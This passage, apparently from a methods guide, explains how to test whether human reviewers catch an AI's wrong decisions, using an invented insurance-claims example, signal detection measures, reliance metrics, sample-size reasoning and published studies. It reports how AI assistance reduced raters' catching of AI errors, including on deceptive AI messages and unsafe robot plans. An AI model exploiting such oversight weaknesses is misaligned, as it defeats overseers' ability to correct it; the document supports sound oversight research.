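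The invented table shows how that could happen. Suppose the 4 errors that reviewers corrected were wrongly refused fire claims worth £40,000 each, and the 10 correct decisions they made wrong became overpayments of £300 each. The review then prevents £160,000 of wrongful refusals at a cost of £3,000, although it lowers the number of correct decisions from 90 to 84. But the errors that reviewers introduce could equally be the more expensive ones. An insurer that defends its review on these grounds has to plant serious errors and show that reviewers catch them.

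People working with an AI can also outperform both people alone and the AI alone, yet still be bad at oversight. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) reanalysed an older experiment in which 1,621 people judged the sentiment of texts or answered logic questions, some alone and some with an AI's advice and explanations. On average, people with the advice outperformed both people alone and the AI. But on every question the AI got wrong, they did worse than people alone. All of the gain came from questions the AI got right, so it would shrink if the AI made more mistakes.

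Beating the better party is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for good oversight. Splitting the results by whether the AI was right is more informative. On the AI's errors, the AI alone scores zero, so the harder test is whether reviewers using the interface are right more often than reviewers who never saw the AI's decision. On its correct decisions, the AI alone scores 100%, and any shortfall in the reviewers' score is the share of those decisions that they wrongly changed.

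Medical Economics reports on an August 2026 essay in *JAMA*, which argues that AI alone does better than human-AI hybrids when it is "consistently superior" to people alone. The argument depends on the word "consistently", because an AI that is right on 90% of all claims may still be worse than a reviewer on claims close to the deadline. An insurer could keep human review for those claims and drop it for the kinds of claim where the AI is consistently better.

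### Is it the AI, or just wrong information?

In the trial with 44 physicians that Sánchez describes, a missing condition leaves the result open to two explanations. Qazi and colleagues (2025) report the trial in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. They randomly assigned the physicians to two groups and gave everyone 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, during which they could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. One group's recommendations were unaltered, while the other's contained deliberate errors in three cases. Three physicians scored the reasoning without knowing which group each answer came from.

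The group with error-free recommendations scored 84.9% on average, and the group with the errors scored 73.3%. Only three of the six cases contained errors, so the difference on those cases was probably larger than the overall 11.6 points, and about 23 points if the other three cases were unaffected. Some physicians may never have seen the errors, because consulting ChatGPT was optional and, according to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of participants consulted it.

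Qazi and colleagues attribute the drop to automation bias. The trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (Akhtar, 2025), had already specified that larger gaps in score would indicate a stronger bias. Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu reply that wrong information misleads people whatever its source. A physician who receives a wrong laboratory result will also diagnose worse, but not because of a bias towards machines. The trial can't settle the disagreement, because all the wrong advice came from an AI.

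To separate the two explanations, a tester could add two groups that receive the same recommendations, with and without errors, but believe an experienced colleague wrote them. The table gives invented scores for the two extreme outcomes.

| Recommendations | Attributed to an AI | Attributed to a colleague, if any wrong information misleads | Attributed to a colleague, if only the AI's errors mislead |
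|---|---|---|---|
| Error-free | 85% | 85% | 85% |
| Errors in three cases | 73% | 73% | 85% |

A real result would probably fall between the extremes. If the colleague's errors lowered the score to 79%, half of the 12-point drop would be specific to the AI. The recommendations have to be worded identically in all groups, or the AI's fluent prose could cause a difference. The choice of colleague also matters, since physicians may follow a senior specialist more readily than a trainee. A fifth group with no recommendations would show how much of the gap comes from wrong advice hurting and how much from right advice helping.

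Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do As AI Say*, ran a similar comparison with chest X-rays. Human experts wrote all of the diagnostic advice, some of it inaccurate, and the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Radiologists rated the advice as lower in quality when it carried the AI label, but inaccurate advice made diagnoses significantly worse whatever its supposed source. According to *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), the label changed neither radiologists' accuracy nor their reliance on the advice.

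This supports the reply by Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu, at least for X-rays. But the education experts described earlier corrected overly harsh marks less well when they believed an AI had given them. Whether the AI label matters seems to depend on the task, so an insurer would have to test its effect on claims.

The right remedy may differ between the two cases, although the wrongly refused customer loses £8,000 in both. If reviewers defer to the AI in particular, training or prompts that encourage them to question it might help. The Qazi group has since tried a behavioural nudge with 72 physicians. If any wrong statement in the file would mislead reviewers just as much, they need an easy way to check the facts.

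### The same reviewers or different ones

The tester can compare the two screens by having every reviewer use both (a within-person design) or by giving each reviewer only one (a between-person design). Within-person designs need fewer people because the tester compares each reviewer with herself, so differences in skill between reviewers don't affect the comparison. Sánchez considers the within-person design a strength of the mammogram study by Dratsch and colleagues, in which every radiologist saw both right and wrong suggestions.

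The disadvantage of having each reviewer use both screens is carry-over, meaning that using the first screen affects how they do on the second. Reviewers may get faster with practice or grow tired. If everyone starts with the old screen, these changes will look like effects of the new one. The usual solution is counterbalancing, where half of the reviewers start with each screen. Reviewers also need different claims the second time, and each set of claims has to appear equally often with each screen.

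Counterbalancing doesn't help when people carry over more from one screen than from the other. Suppose reviewers catch 50% of errors with the old screen and 60% with the new one, which highlights the report date. Reviewers who start with the new screen learn to look for the date and still catch 58% when they move to the old one. The average for the old screen is then (50 + 58) ÷ 2 = 54%, and the new screen's advantage appears to be 6 points instead of 10. The tester can check for this by comparing only the first sessions, but that is a between-person design with less data.

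Sometimes people must work without the AI first, because they can't forget what it teaches them. In *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025), people always answered three questions alone before answering nine with a chatbot's help, so improvement from practice could have been mistaken for a benefit of the AI. Riedl and Weidmann checked this using another 3,056 answers that people had given alone during the second phase. The order did not explain the gains, and the main analysis had, if anything, slightly underestimated them.

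Between-person designs avoid carry-over, but the tester needs to assign reviewers to screens at random. If the insurer let reviewers choose, enthusiasts for AI would probably pick the new screen. Beck and colleagues found that enthusiasts caught fewer errors than sceptics, so a good screen could look bad. With a small team, the tester should randomise separately among new and experienced reviewers, because chance could put most of the experienced ones in one group.

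Random assignment prevents selection bias only when the groups are compared as they were assigned. In the Qazi trial, comparing physicians who consulted ChatGPT with those who didn't could introduce this bias, because the physicians chose whether to consult it, and those who felt unsure of a diagnosis may have been more likely to do so.

### Asking for an answer before showing the AI's

Even a well-randomised comparison doesn't show whether the AI changed a particular reviewer's mind. If she approves the AI's refusal of the burst-pipe claim, she may have followed the AI, or she may have been going to refuse the claim anyway.

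Researchers often ask people for an answer before and after showing them the AI's output, to see whether the AI led them into a mistake. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), participants made a prediction and rated their confidence, then saw the AI's prediction with an explanation, and finally made a second prediction. If the AI wrongly says "refuse" and a reviewer's final answer is also "refuse", the first answer shows whether the reviewer switched from "pay" or had already made the mistake.

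Chang and colleagues used first answers in this way for half of their design. With the chatbot's help, people corrected 54% of their wrong first answers and changed 10% of their right ones to wrong ones. Some of those changes may have come from seeing the question a second time rather than from the chatbot.

Asking a reviewer for her own answer before she sees the AI's decision makes reliance measurable, but it also changes the behaviour the tester wants to measure. She has to read the file first, which is why designers also use this step, a form of cognitive forcing, to counter overreliance. She may also want to defend an answer once she has given it. A catch rate from such a test may not apply to a screen that shows the AI's decision straight away.

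Chang and colleagues expected this problem and randomly assigned people either to answer first or to go directly to the chatbot. The stronger of their two models beat the weaker one by 25 points when the models worked on their own. The gap shrank to 9 points when people went directly to the chatbot and to 5 when they answered first. Answering first may have led people to depend less on the model, but a 4-point difference is too small to prove much.

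Hussein Keke, Eisenhardt and Meske (2026), in *Thinking Twice*, found a much larger effect. They gave 130 people two well-known brain teasers whose obvious answers are wrong. People without help scored 33%, those who could consult ChatGPT from the start scored 49%, and those who first had the option of answering alone scored 67%. The last group also used twice as many of the prepared ChatGPT prompts as the second (52 against 26), although both had access to the same help.

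ChatGPT's answers in this experiment were always right, so consulting it more could only improve the score. The result shows that a first answer can change how people use an AI, but not whether it helps them catch errors. The researchers also excluded 17 people after assignment for inconsistent responses, such as saying they had used ChatGPT when they hadn't opened a prompt. That left groups of 50, 41 and 39, which may no longer have been fully comparable.

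Professionals may react differently from people solving puzzles. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato and colleagues (2022) showed 19 veterinary radiologists an AI's findings either at the start or after they had made a provisional decision. Those who had to decide first rated the AI's advice as less useful.

The insurer could randomly assign some reviewers to give a first answer before they see the AI's decision, then compare their final decisions with those of reviewers who see the AI's decision immediately. If the two groups catch and repair similar shares of errors, the first answers are probably a fair guide to what happens in both. If the shares differ, asking for a first answer in effect creates a different interface, and the tester should report its results separately.

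The tester can avoid asking anyone twice by comparing reviewers who see the AI's decisions with reviewers who work without the AI, as in *To Trust or to Think*. That comparison shows how many more decisions the AI changed from right to wrong than from wrong to right, but not which reviewers changed their minds.

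## Scoring detection and repair, and deciding how many people to test

Suppose the tester has run the claims test with both screens. Each reviewer judged 50 of the AI's decisions, 10 of which were wrong. The table gives invented results for a typical reviewer. A verdict is correct when the reviewer rejects a wrong decision or accepts a right one.

| | Old screen | New screen |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions rejected, out of 10 | 4 | 6 |
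| Right decisions rejected, out of 40 | 4 | 10 |
| Catch rate | 40% | 60% |
| False-alarm rate | 10% | 25% |
| Correct verdicts | 80% | 72% |

With the new screen, reviewers catch 50% more errors but give fewer correct verdicts overall. A reviewer who accepted all 50 decisions unread would score 80%. Neither the number of errors caught nor the share of correct verdicts is enough to show whether reviewers have become better at telling wrong decisions from right ones.

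### Sensitivity and the criterion

Signal detection theory separates that ability from a general readiness to reject. Psychologists first applied it to perception, such as whether a listener hears a tone in noise. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, list later uses in lie detection, jury decisions and factory inspection. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply it to people who oversee AI systems and have to detect inaccurate and unfair outputs.

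Signal detection theory assumes that each decision gives the reviewer some amount of evidence of a fault. Wrong decisions give more on average, but a right refusal with a badly worded reason can look worse than a wrong one with a well-worded reason. The evidence therefore forms two overlapping bell curves, one for right decisions and one, centered higher, for wrong decisions. The reviewer sets a cutoff, called the criterion, and rejects every decision whose evidence is above it.

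The catch rate is the share of wrong decisions above the cutoff, and the false-alarm rate is the share of right decisions above it. Lowering the cutoff raises both. Reviewers can catch more errors with fewer false alarms only if the curves for right and wrong decisions overlap less, for example because the screen shows the report date next to the AI's reason.

Sensitivity (d') is the distance between the peaks of the two curves, measured in standard deviations. The criterion (c) is the distance from the point where the curves cross to the reviewer's cutoff. Both come from the two rates through the function z, which converts a percentage into standard deviations on a bell curve, so that z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1:

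d' = z(catch rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(catch rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

A d' of 0 means that the reviewer can't tell wrong decisions from right ones at all. A positive c means that she wants a lot of evidence before she rejects anything, and a negative c means that she rejects readily. For the two screens:

| | z(catch rate) | z(false-alarm rate) | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
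| Old screen | −0.253 | −1.282 | 1.03 | 0.77 |
| New screen | 0.253 | −0.674 | 0.93 | 0.21 |

Reviewers catch more errors with the new screen only because they reject more of everything. With the old screen and a criterion lowered to 0.21, they would have caught about 62% of the errors with a false-alarm rate of about 23%, slightly better on both counts than with the new screen.

The distinction affects what the insurer should do next. Stanislaw and Todorov give the example of factory inspectors, who often find fewer faulty items as their shift goes on. This is usually because their criterion changes, and the remedies for that would fail if the inspectors were losing sensitivity. A claims reviewer with a low d' needs better information or training, whereas one whose criterion is too high may only need different instructions.

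### When d' goes wrong

When each reviewer sees only ten errors, some will catch all of them or none, and z(100%) and z(0%) are infinite. The log-linear correction avoids this by adding 0.5 to each of the counts of catches and false alarms, and 1 to each of the counts of wrong and right decisions. A reviewer with 10 catches out of 10 and 4 false alarms out of 40 then has rates of 10.5/11 and 4.5/41, which give a d' of 2.92.

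A common alternative adjusts only the extreme rates. *Corrections for extreme proportions and their biasing effects* (Hautus, 1995) compared the two methods on simulated observers. With a true d' of 3, a false-alarm rate of 5% and 100 trials, the alternative gave an average d' of 3.12 and the log-linear correction gave 2.98. The log-linear correction was generally less biased and always underestimated d', while the alternative could overestimate or underestimate it. A tester should apply the log-linear correction to every reviewer, including those without extreme rates. It would lower the two screens' d' to 1.00 and 0.89 without changing their order.

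Pooling everyone's answers before calculating d' makes extreme rates rare, but it can make good reviewers look worse than they are. For example, two reviewers might both have a d' of 2. One is reluctant to reject, with a catch rate of 50% and a false-alarm rate of 2%, and the other rejects readily, with rates of 98% and 50%. Their average rates are 74% and 26%, which give a d' of only 1.28.

The formulas also assume that the two bell curves are equally wide, which is doubtful in a claims test because the tester deliberately mixes obvious errors with subtle ones, and this spreads out the evidence for wrong decisions. When the curves differ in width, d' changes with the criterion. If the curve for wrong decisions were about 20% wider than the other, the change of criterion would explain the whole gap between 1.03 and 0.93, and reviewers would have the same underlying ability with both screens.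 The gap therefore doesn't show that the new screen made reviewers worse.

The tester can't tell how wide the curves are from accept-or-reject answers alone. If reviewers instead rate each decision from "certainly right" to "certainly wrong", the tester can calculate both rates at several cutoffs and plot them against each other. The area under this plot is the chance that a reviewer shown one wrong and one right decision side by side would pick out the wrong one. Assuming the original curves are equally wide, that chance is about 77% for the old screen and 74% for the new one.

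### A shifted criterion behind similar accuracy

Benk and Miller (2026) report in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* that an interface can shift people's criterion without visibly affecting their accuracy. They analysed data from 290 people who judged whether a given theme was present in sets of 16 words. GPT-4 had produced the AI's help in advance, and that help was right 70% of the time. One group had no help. Three groups saw a recommendation, either alone, with an explanation, or with tools for exploring other interpretations. A fifth group could explore the evidence but saw no recommendation. Everyone did ten trials with feedback and ten without.

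The groups did not differ significantly in overall accuracy or d', but they did in their criterion for saying that a theme was present. The criterion was about 1.16 without help, and lower by 0.19 with a recommendation, by 0.34 with a recommendation and an explanation, and by 0.21 with a recommendation and the exploration tools. People who explored the evidence without a recommendation did not differ significantly from those without help, but they took 48.5 seconds per puzzle, while those who saw only a recommendation took 28.9.

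Benk and Miller go somewhat too far in calling this shift a hidden bias and in saying that experts are as susceptible to it as novices. People without help had a very strict criterion, so a lower one may have been an improvement, depending on how common the themes were and how serious each kind of mistake was. The "experts" were members of the public who knew more about the task. A non-significant difference in accuracy also doesn't show that accuracy was identical, particularly with so few trials per person.

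The study also doesn't measure oversight directly, because it counts finding a theme as a "hit" whether the AI was right or wrong. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) uses a third definition, counting acceptance of correct advice as a hit. A "liberal" person in that model accepts advice readily, while a liberal claims reviewer rejects readily. A tester who compares criteria from different studies has to check what counted as a hit in each.

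### What each mistake costs

Suppose the AI gets 2% of claims wrong in daily work, so 1,000 claims contain 20 errors. The next table uses the rates from the test, which is optimistic because reviewers usually need more evidence before rejecting a claim when errors are rare.

| Out of 1,000 claims | Old screen | New screen |
|---|---|---|
| Errors caught | 8 | 12 |
| Errors missed | 12 | 8 |
| False alarms | 98 | 245 |
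| Share of rejections that are justified | 7.5% | 4.7% |

The new screen catches 4 more errors but also produces 147 more false alarms, or about 37 for each extra error caught. In the test, where errors were ten times as common, it produced only 3 more false alarms for each extra error caught.

Whether 37 false alarms are worth one more catch depends on the costs of a false alarm and a missed error. Suppose a senior colleague rechecks every rejected claim and settles it correctly. Each false alarm costs £20 in staff time, and each missed error costs £1,000 on average, after subtracting the £20 that a recheck would have cost. The new screen then saves £4,000 in missed errors and adds £2,940 in false alarms, so it is better. If a missed error cost £500, the new screen would save only £2,000 and the old one would be better. The two screens cost the same when a missed error costs £735.

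The insurer could also do without the first review, by accepting every decision or by sending every decision to the senior colleague. Leaving out the first reviewers' pay, the cheapest choice depends on how many false alarms would cost as much as one missed error:

| One missed error costs as much as | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|
| fewer than 12 false alarms | Accept every decision |
| 12 to 37 false alarms | Old screen |
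| 37 to 92 false alarms | New screen |
| more than 92 false alarms | Recheck every decision |

These choices take each screen's criterion as fixed, but the insurer may be able to change it. Rejecting a decision pays when the chance that it is wrong, multiplied by the cost of missing an error, exceeds the chance that it is right, multiplied by the cost of a false alarm. The reviewer should therefore reject a decision when the evidence she sees is more than β times as likely to come from a wrong decision as from a right one, where

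β = (share of decisions that are right ÷ share that are wrong) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss).

Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, give a fuller version that also counts the value of correct verdicts. They add the value of a correct acceptance to the cost of a false alarm, and the value of a catch to the cost of a miss. The formulas in Stanislaw and Todorov imply that the best criterion is then

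c = ln(β) ÷ d'.

If the error rate is 2% and a miss costs 50 times as much as a false alarm, β is 49 × 1/50 = 0.98 and the best c is −0.02. In 1,000 claims, reviewers who used that criterion with the old screen would catch about 14 of the 20 errors and raise about 304 false alarms. The misses and false alarms would cost about £12,000, compared with £12,900 for the new screen and £13,960 for the old screen with the present criterion. So the insurer would do best to keep the old screen and get its reviewers to reject more readily.

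Getting them to do so may be difficult. *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives* (Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues, 2015) cites several experiments in which people did not easily adapt their criterion to the costs and rewards. So the insurer would need to test a new instruction just as it would test a new screen.

Average costs can also suggest the wrong criterion. Lynn and colleagues use the example of cycling to work when it might rain to show that the best criterion for an average cost is not the average of the best criteria for high and low costs. Here, a single criterion of −0.02 would suit neither £8,000 claims nor small ones. If wrongly refusing an £8,000 claim costs 400 times as much as a false alarm, the best c for such claims is about −2.0, which means rechecking nearly all of them. If an error on a small claim costs only 10 times as much, the best c is about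 1.5, and reviewers should reject only the most glaring cases.

### Adding the repair step

So far, a senior colleague has settled every rejected claim. If the reviewer's own correction is final, the tester also has to score that correction. Suppose the reviewer catches 6 of the 10 errors with the new screen and properly corrects 4 of them. Her repair rate is 4 out of 10, or 40%. With the old screen, she catches 4 errors and properly corrects 3, so her repair rate is 30%.

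A higher repair rate can come with worse decisions overall. If every false alarm replaces a right decision with a wrong one, 39 of the 50 claims end up right with the old screen and 34 with the new one, compared with 40 for the AI alone. If the AI's error rate is 2%, then out of 1,000 claims, 888 end up right with the old screen, 743 with the new one and 980 with the AI alone. The tester should therefore report the repair rate together with the share of right decisions that reviewers change to wrong ones.

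All-or-nothing scoring also hides how far a correction falls short. If the AI offers £800 on an £8,000 claim and a reviewer changes it to £7,900, this is scored as a failed repair, even though the reviewer has recovered most of the customer's money. For payment amounts, the tester can report the average remaining error in pounds alongside the repair score.

### Measures that need a first answer

If reviewers answer before they see the AI's decision, the tester can score how their answers change afterward. The table breaks down the 50 claims that the same invented reviewer checked with the new screen.

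| AI's decision | Her first answer | Claims | What she does after seeing the AI's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 25 | Keeps her answer |
| Right | Wrong | 15 | Switches to the AI's answer on 5, keeps her own on 10 |
| Wrong | Right | 6 | Keeps her answer on 4, switches to the AI's on 2 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 4 | Accepts the AI's answer on 2, enters another wrong amount on 2 |

Relative AI reliance is how often a person switches to the AI's answer when their first answer was wrong and the AI was right. Here it is 5/15, or 33%. Relative self-reliance is how often a person keeps their first answer when it was right and the AI was wrong. Here it is 4/6, or 67%. Someone who always chose correctly between the two answers would score 100% on both. Von Felten and colleagues reported these two measures as the switching and keeping rates for their two disease models.

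The measures fit into a simple formula for accuracy, which *Beyond AI advice* expresses in terms of hits and false alarms:

final accuracy = share where both are right + (share where only the person is right × relative self-reliance) + (share where only the AI is right × relative AI reliance).

In the example, that is 25/50 + (6/50 × 4/6) + (15/50 × 5/15) = 34/50, or 68%. Neither measure means much alone. For example, a relative self-reliance of 90% helps reviewers little if they are rarely right when the AI is wrong.

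Both measures leave out cases where the person's first answer matches the AI's, because nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI or thought the same. In the example, that leaves 21 of the 50 claims, and only 6 of those count toward relative self-reliance. The omission matters for oversight because a good interface should help a reviewer see errors that she would have made herself. If a redesigned screen does this, the improvement does not count toward relative self-reliance, because her first answer was wrong.

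For payment amounts, researchers sometimes use the weight of advice, which is how far a person moved towards the AI's figure divided by the gap between their first figure and the AI's. A reviewer who first says £3,000, sees the AI's £4,000 and settles on £3,750 has a weight of advice of 0.75. The score would be the same whether the correct amount was £4,000 or £3,000, so it doesn't measure whether the reviewer was right to rely on the AI.

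### Accuracy split by whether the AI was right

Splitting the same reviewer's results by whether the AI was right shows a loss that her overall accuracy hides. She got 31 of the 50 claims right in her first answers and 34 in her final ones, but she did worse on the AI's errors:

| | First answers | Final answers |
|---|---|---|
| All 50 claims | 62% | 68% |
| The 40 the AI got right | 62.5% | 75% |
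| The 10 the AI got wrong | 60% | 40% |

Shi and colleagues found the same pattern when they gave real raters AI assistance. The last row has to be checked against the one above it, because someone who always did the opposite of the AI on simple pay-or-refuse decisions would score 100% on the cases it got wrong and 0% on the cases it got right.

Shi and colleagues also define two shares for judging whether a person and an AI could achieve complementarity:

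- The opportunity is the share of all cases where the person is right and the AI is wrong.
- The risk is the share of all cases where the person is wrong and the AI is right.

Her first answers give an opportunity of 6/50, or 12%, and a risk of 15/50, or 30%. Someone who always knew whether to believe her or the AI would be right whenever either was, which is 92% of the time (80% + 12%). The gain over the better of the two alone always equals the smaller of the opportunity and the risk, here 12 points. Her final answers give an opportunity of only 8%, so showing her the AI's decisions reduced it by a third.

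The opportunity is easy to overestimate, because guessing also produces it. If an AI is right 80% of the time, someone who tossed a coin for each pay-or-refuse decision would be right on half of the AI's errors, which gives an opportunity of 10%. Nobody could exploit that 10%, because the coin tosses carry no information about which of the AI's decisions are wrong. A tester should compare the opportunity with what guessing would produce before telling the insurer that its reviewers could add 12 points.

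### Agreement, influence and their limits

In *Under what influence*, Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues (2026) offer measures intended to show what agreement rates miss. They applied these measures to four medical studies in which clinicians gave a first answer, saw an AI's advice and then gave a final answer. The paper reports a total of 330 clinicians, but its numbers for the four studies add up to 314. The table shows some of the results.

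| | Endoscopy | X-ray | ECG | MRI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 274 | 7 | 21 | 12 |
| Final answers that agreed with the AI | 81% | 72% | 79% | 71% |
| Answers that clinicians changed | 8% | 24% | 10% | 6% |
| Influence index | 0.13 | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.00 |
| Self-anchoring | 1.90 | 0.20 | 0.96 | 6.94 |
| Appropriate influence | −0.05 | −0.22 | 0.04 | −0.59 |

The influence index is the chance-corrected agreement between people's final answers and the AI's, minus the same figure for the answers they gave before seeing the AI's advice. Clinicians agreed with the AI about equally often in the X-ray and MRI studies, but the advice moved them towards the AI's answers only in the X-ray study. In the MRI study, the radiologists were already right 79% of the time and the AI 80%, so they mostly agreed with it before seeing the advice. The index measures only persuasion, so an AI that persuaded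 people to accept wrong answers would also score well.

Self-anchoring is the number of times clinicians kept a wrong answer after receiving correct advice, divided by the number of times they switched to the correct answer. It was above 1 for the MRI radiologists, which means they kept the wrong answer more often than they switched. A similar measure of automation bias is the number of times clinicians gave up a correct answer after receiving wrong advice, divided by the number of times they kept the correct answer. It was below 1 in all four studies.

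Campagner and colleagues prefer these ratios to relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance, partly because the ratios use all the cases and so have a larger effective sample. That advantage is doubtful, because the automation-bias ratio in the invented example still compares 2 claims with 4, and dividing both numbers by 50 adds no information about how a reviewer responds to wrong advice.

The last row of the table, appropriate influence, is the hardest to defend. It is meant to show whether people relied on the AI more appropriately than chance would predict. It is negative for the X-ray study, even though the odds of a correct answer doubled there after clinicians saw the advice, the largest improvement of the four studies. A scoring rule probably explains this. When a clinician and the AI are both right, the case counts as appropriate only if the clinician becomes more confident,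 so an orthopaedist who was already sure of the right answer and stayed equally sure counts as a failure.

The X-ray figures also come from only seven people reading 12 images each. Those 84 answers are too few to establish the interface's index as 0.27.

### Why 400 judgements are not 400 trials

Suppose 40 reviewers each judge 10 errors and catch half of them overall. If the 400 judgements were independent, the 95% margin of error would be about 5 points. They aren't independent, because careful reviewers tend to catch more errors than careless ones. The domain experts described earlier, who accepted between 8% and 58% of the wrong labels, show how large such differences can be.

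The within-reviewer correlation expresses how much more alike one reviewer's judgements are than those of different reviewers. It is 0 if reviewers are interchangeable and 1 if each reviewer catches either everything or nothing. With m errors per reviewer and a correlation of r, the number of judgements shrinks by a factor called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × r.

For 10 errors and a correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8, so the 400 judgements are worth about 143 independent ones. The margin becomes

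1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 143) = 0.082,

or about 8 points. If another 40 reviewers use the other screen, the margin for the difference between the two groups is √2 times as large, or about 12 points. The insurer could then be reasonably confident about a gain of 20 points in the catch rate, but a gain of 10 might be chance.

Adding reviewers reduces the margin of error much more than adding errors does. Doubling the errors to 20 per reviewer reduces the margin for a single group from 8.2 to 7.6 points, and even an unlimited number of errors would leave it at 6.9. Doubling the reviewers to 80 instead reduces it to 5.8.

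The insurer should plan the test around the smallest improvement that would justify the new screen. With the same correlation, a test needs about 27 reviewers per group for an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 40% to 60%, and about 109 per group for a rise from 45% to 55%. An insurer with 40 reviewers can't run the second test with separate groups, but it could have every reviewer use both screens. With 10 errors on each screen, the margin of error for the difference would be about 6 points, provided that the new screen helps everyone about equally. A pilot with a few reviewers can give a rough estimate of the correlation, but the tester should repeat the calculation with a higher value in case that estimate is too low.

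### Reviewers and claims are both samples

These margins account for chance in which reviewers were tested, but they treat the 10 errors as fixed. The insurer wants to know about next year's errors, and the 10 in the test are only a sample. Suppose the new screen helps a lot with dates and hardly at all with policy exclusions, so that its effect across errors has a standard deviation of 15 points. With 10 errors, that variation alone gives a margin of about 9 points, however many reviewers are tested. Using both versions of the claims test reduces this margin because together they contain 20 errors.

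Published margins of error often account for only one of the two samples, the questions or the people. Shi and colleagues calculated theirs by resampling questions but not raters, who gave about 86 judgements each on average. Their margins show how the results might vary with other questions, but don't fully account for variation between raters.

A mixed-effects model handles both at once. It estimates the effect of the screen while allowing each reviewer and each claim to differ from the average. One version uses the same quantities as signal detection theory:

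z(chance of rejection) = −c + d' × w,

where w is ½ for a wrong decision and −½ for a right one. The tester lets c and d' differ between screens and adds two kinds of variation. Reviewers can differ in their criterion and their sensitivity, and some claims can attract more rejections than others. The model then estimates whether the new screen changed d', c or both, and a reviewer who catches all ten errors no longer needs a special correction. If the effect of the screen may differ between reviewers or between claims, the model has to allow for that as well, or its margins will be too narrow.

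Scores can also vary when experts who mark written corrections differ in strictness, or when a live AI gives reviewers different outputs for the same claim. Peh and colleagues treat these as separate sources of measurement error and suggest running the same input many times to measure the AI's part. They also note a consistent finding from performance tests in education, that a person's score depends heavily on which tasks they get. An insurer that wants to rank individual reviewers therefore needs to test each one on far more errors than an insurer that only wants to compare two screens.

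### Naming the main measure in advance

A tester who looks at this many measures can nearly always find one that favours the new screen. In the invented results, the catch rate and the repair rate went up, but d' and the shares of correct verdicts and right final decisions went down. Even if a new screen made no difference, a tester who checked five unrelated measures would have a 23% chance of finding at least one "significant" result.

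Research on reliance has no standard measure. Raees and Papangelis found three different conceptions of appropriate reliance in the 22 experiments they reviewed. Seven experiments reported that an intervention improved appropriate reliance, five that it made it worse, and six that it had no clear effect. When the measures differ, it is hard to tell how much such results conflict.

The remedy is to register the main measure publicly, with a date, before the first reviewer starts. Testers can still explore the data afterwards, as long as they say so. After registering their study, Von Felten and colleagues added a variable for trial order and left some of their registered hypotheses out of the paper. They disclosed both changes, and anyone can check the registration.

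For the insurer, a sensible main measure is the cost of missed errors and false alarms per 1,000 claims at the real error rate, because it weights both rates by how much they matter at work. The tester should register the assumed costs in advance, since choosing them afterwards could make either screen look better. The tester should also register what counts as a catch, how many reviewers will take part, which ones will be excluded and which model will produce the margins. d' and c can be listed as secondary measures, to explain why one screen costs less than the other.

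## What tests of interface features have found

Designers have tried suggested answers, written reasons, confidence labels, warnings and a rule that reviewers decide before they see the AI's decision. Several of these features raise overall accuracy, but that is weak evidence that they improve oversight. The insurer's AI is right on most claims, so a reviewer can raise her accuracy just by following it more often.

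### AI help with the judging

When a task is long or unfamiliar, an AI assistant can do part of the overseer's work. Shi and colleagues tested this with 416 paid raters, who gave 35,613 judgements on 3,957 items from eight datasets. Raters decided, for example, whether an AI's message was deceptive or whether a household robot should carry out a plan. Three people judged each item in each condition, and the researchers used their most common answer.

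Some raters worked alone and others had one of two kinds of assistance. In top-N assistance, Claude Sonnet listed up to three candidate answers with a short reason for each. The answers appeared in random order with Sonnet's top answer unmarked, to help raters notice when it was wrong. In iterative subtask delegation, Gemini split the task into smaller questions, filled in the answers it was confident about and left the rest to the rater. It then split the unsolved parts further or combined the answers into a draft for the rater to review. This was meant to direct raters' effort to the parts where the model was unsure.

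The table shows how the raters' accuracy differed with assistance. "The model" is Sonnet in the first column and Gemini in the second, each answering without a person.

| | Candidate answers | Subtasks |
|---|---|---|
| All items | 62.5% → 61.7% | 62.5% → 64.5% |
| Items the model got wrong | 36.7% → 20.6% | 36.2% → 21.8% |
| Items the model got right | up 7.3 points | up 11.5 points |

Out of 1,000 such items, Sonnet would get about 347 wrong. Raters working alone would correct 127 of those errors, and raters with candidate answers would correct 71. The assisted raters would also get 48 more items right among those Sonnet answered correctly, so overall accuracy would hardly change. But an organisation that uses Sonnet already has those right answers. Its raters can help only by correcting Sonnet's errors, and they would correct 44% fewer with candidate answers than without them.

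The robot-plan test comes closest to a claims test, because raters have to reject bad plans and accept good ones. Without assistance, raters correctly rejected 89.7% of the detailed unsafe plans. They rejected 81.2% with candidate answers and 84.9% with subtasks, while their accuracy on safe plans rose. Assistance apparently made raters more likely to accept plans, whether safe or unsafe.

Both methods raised accuracy by more than 30 points on one dataset, about when law or medical guidance calls for treating groups of people differently. On the part of that dataset held back for testing, raters alone scored 37.9%, Sonnet 84.5% and Gemini 72.4%, so people could gain a lot by following either model. On a set of factual questions that called for web searches, candidate answers lowered accuracy by 26.3 points. The assistant could not search, which probably made its candidates worse.

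Listing alternatives did not work as the researchers had hoped. On the deception questions, when Sonnet's top candidate was wrong and another was right, raters who picked from the list chose the right one only 11% of the time. Splitting questions into subtasks also worked differently than planned. On questions about cultural knowledge, Gemini completed 96% of the subtasks itself, so people mostly reviewed its answers instead of supplying missing ones.

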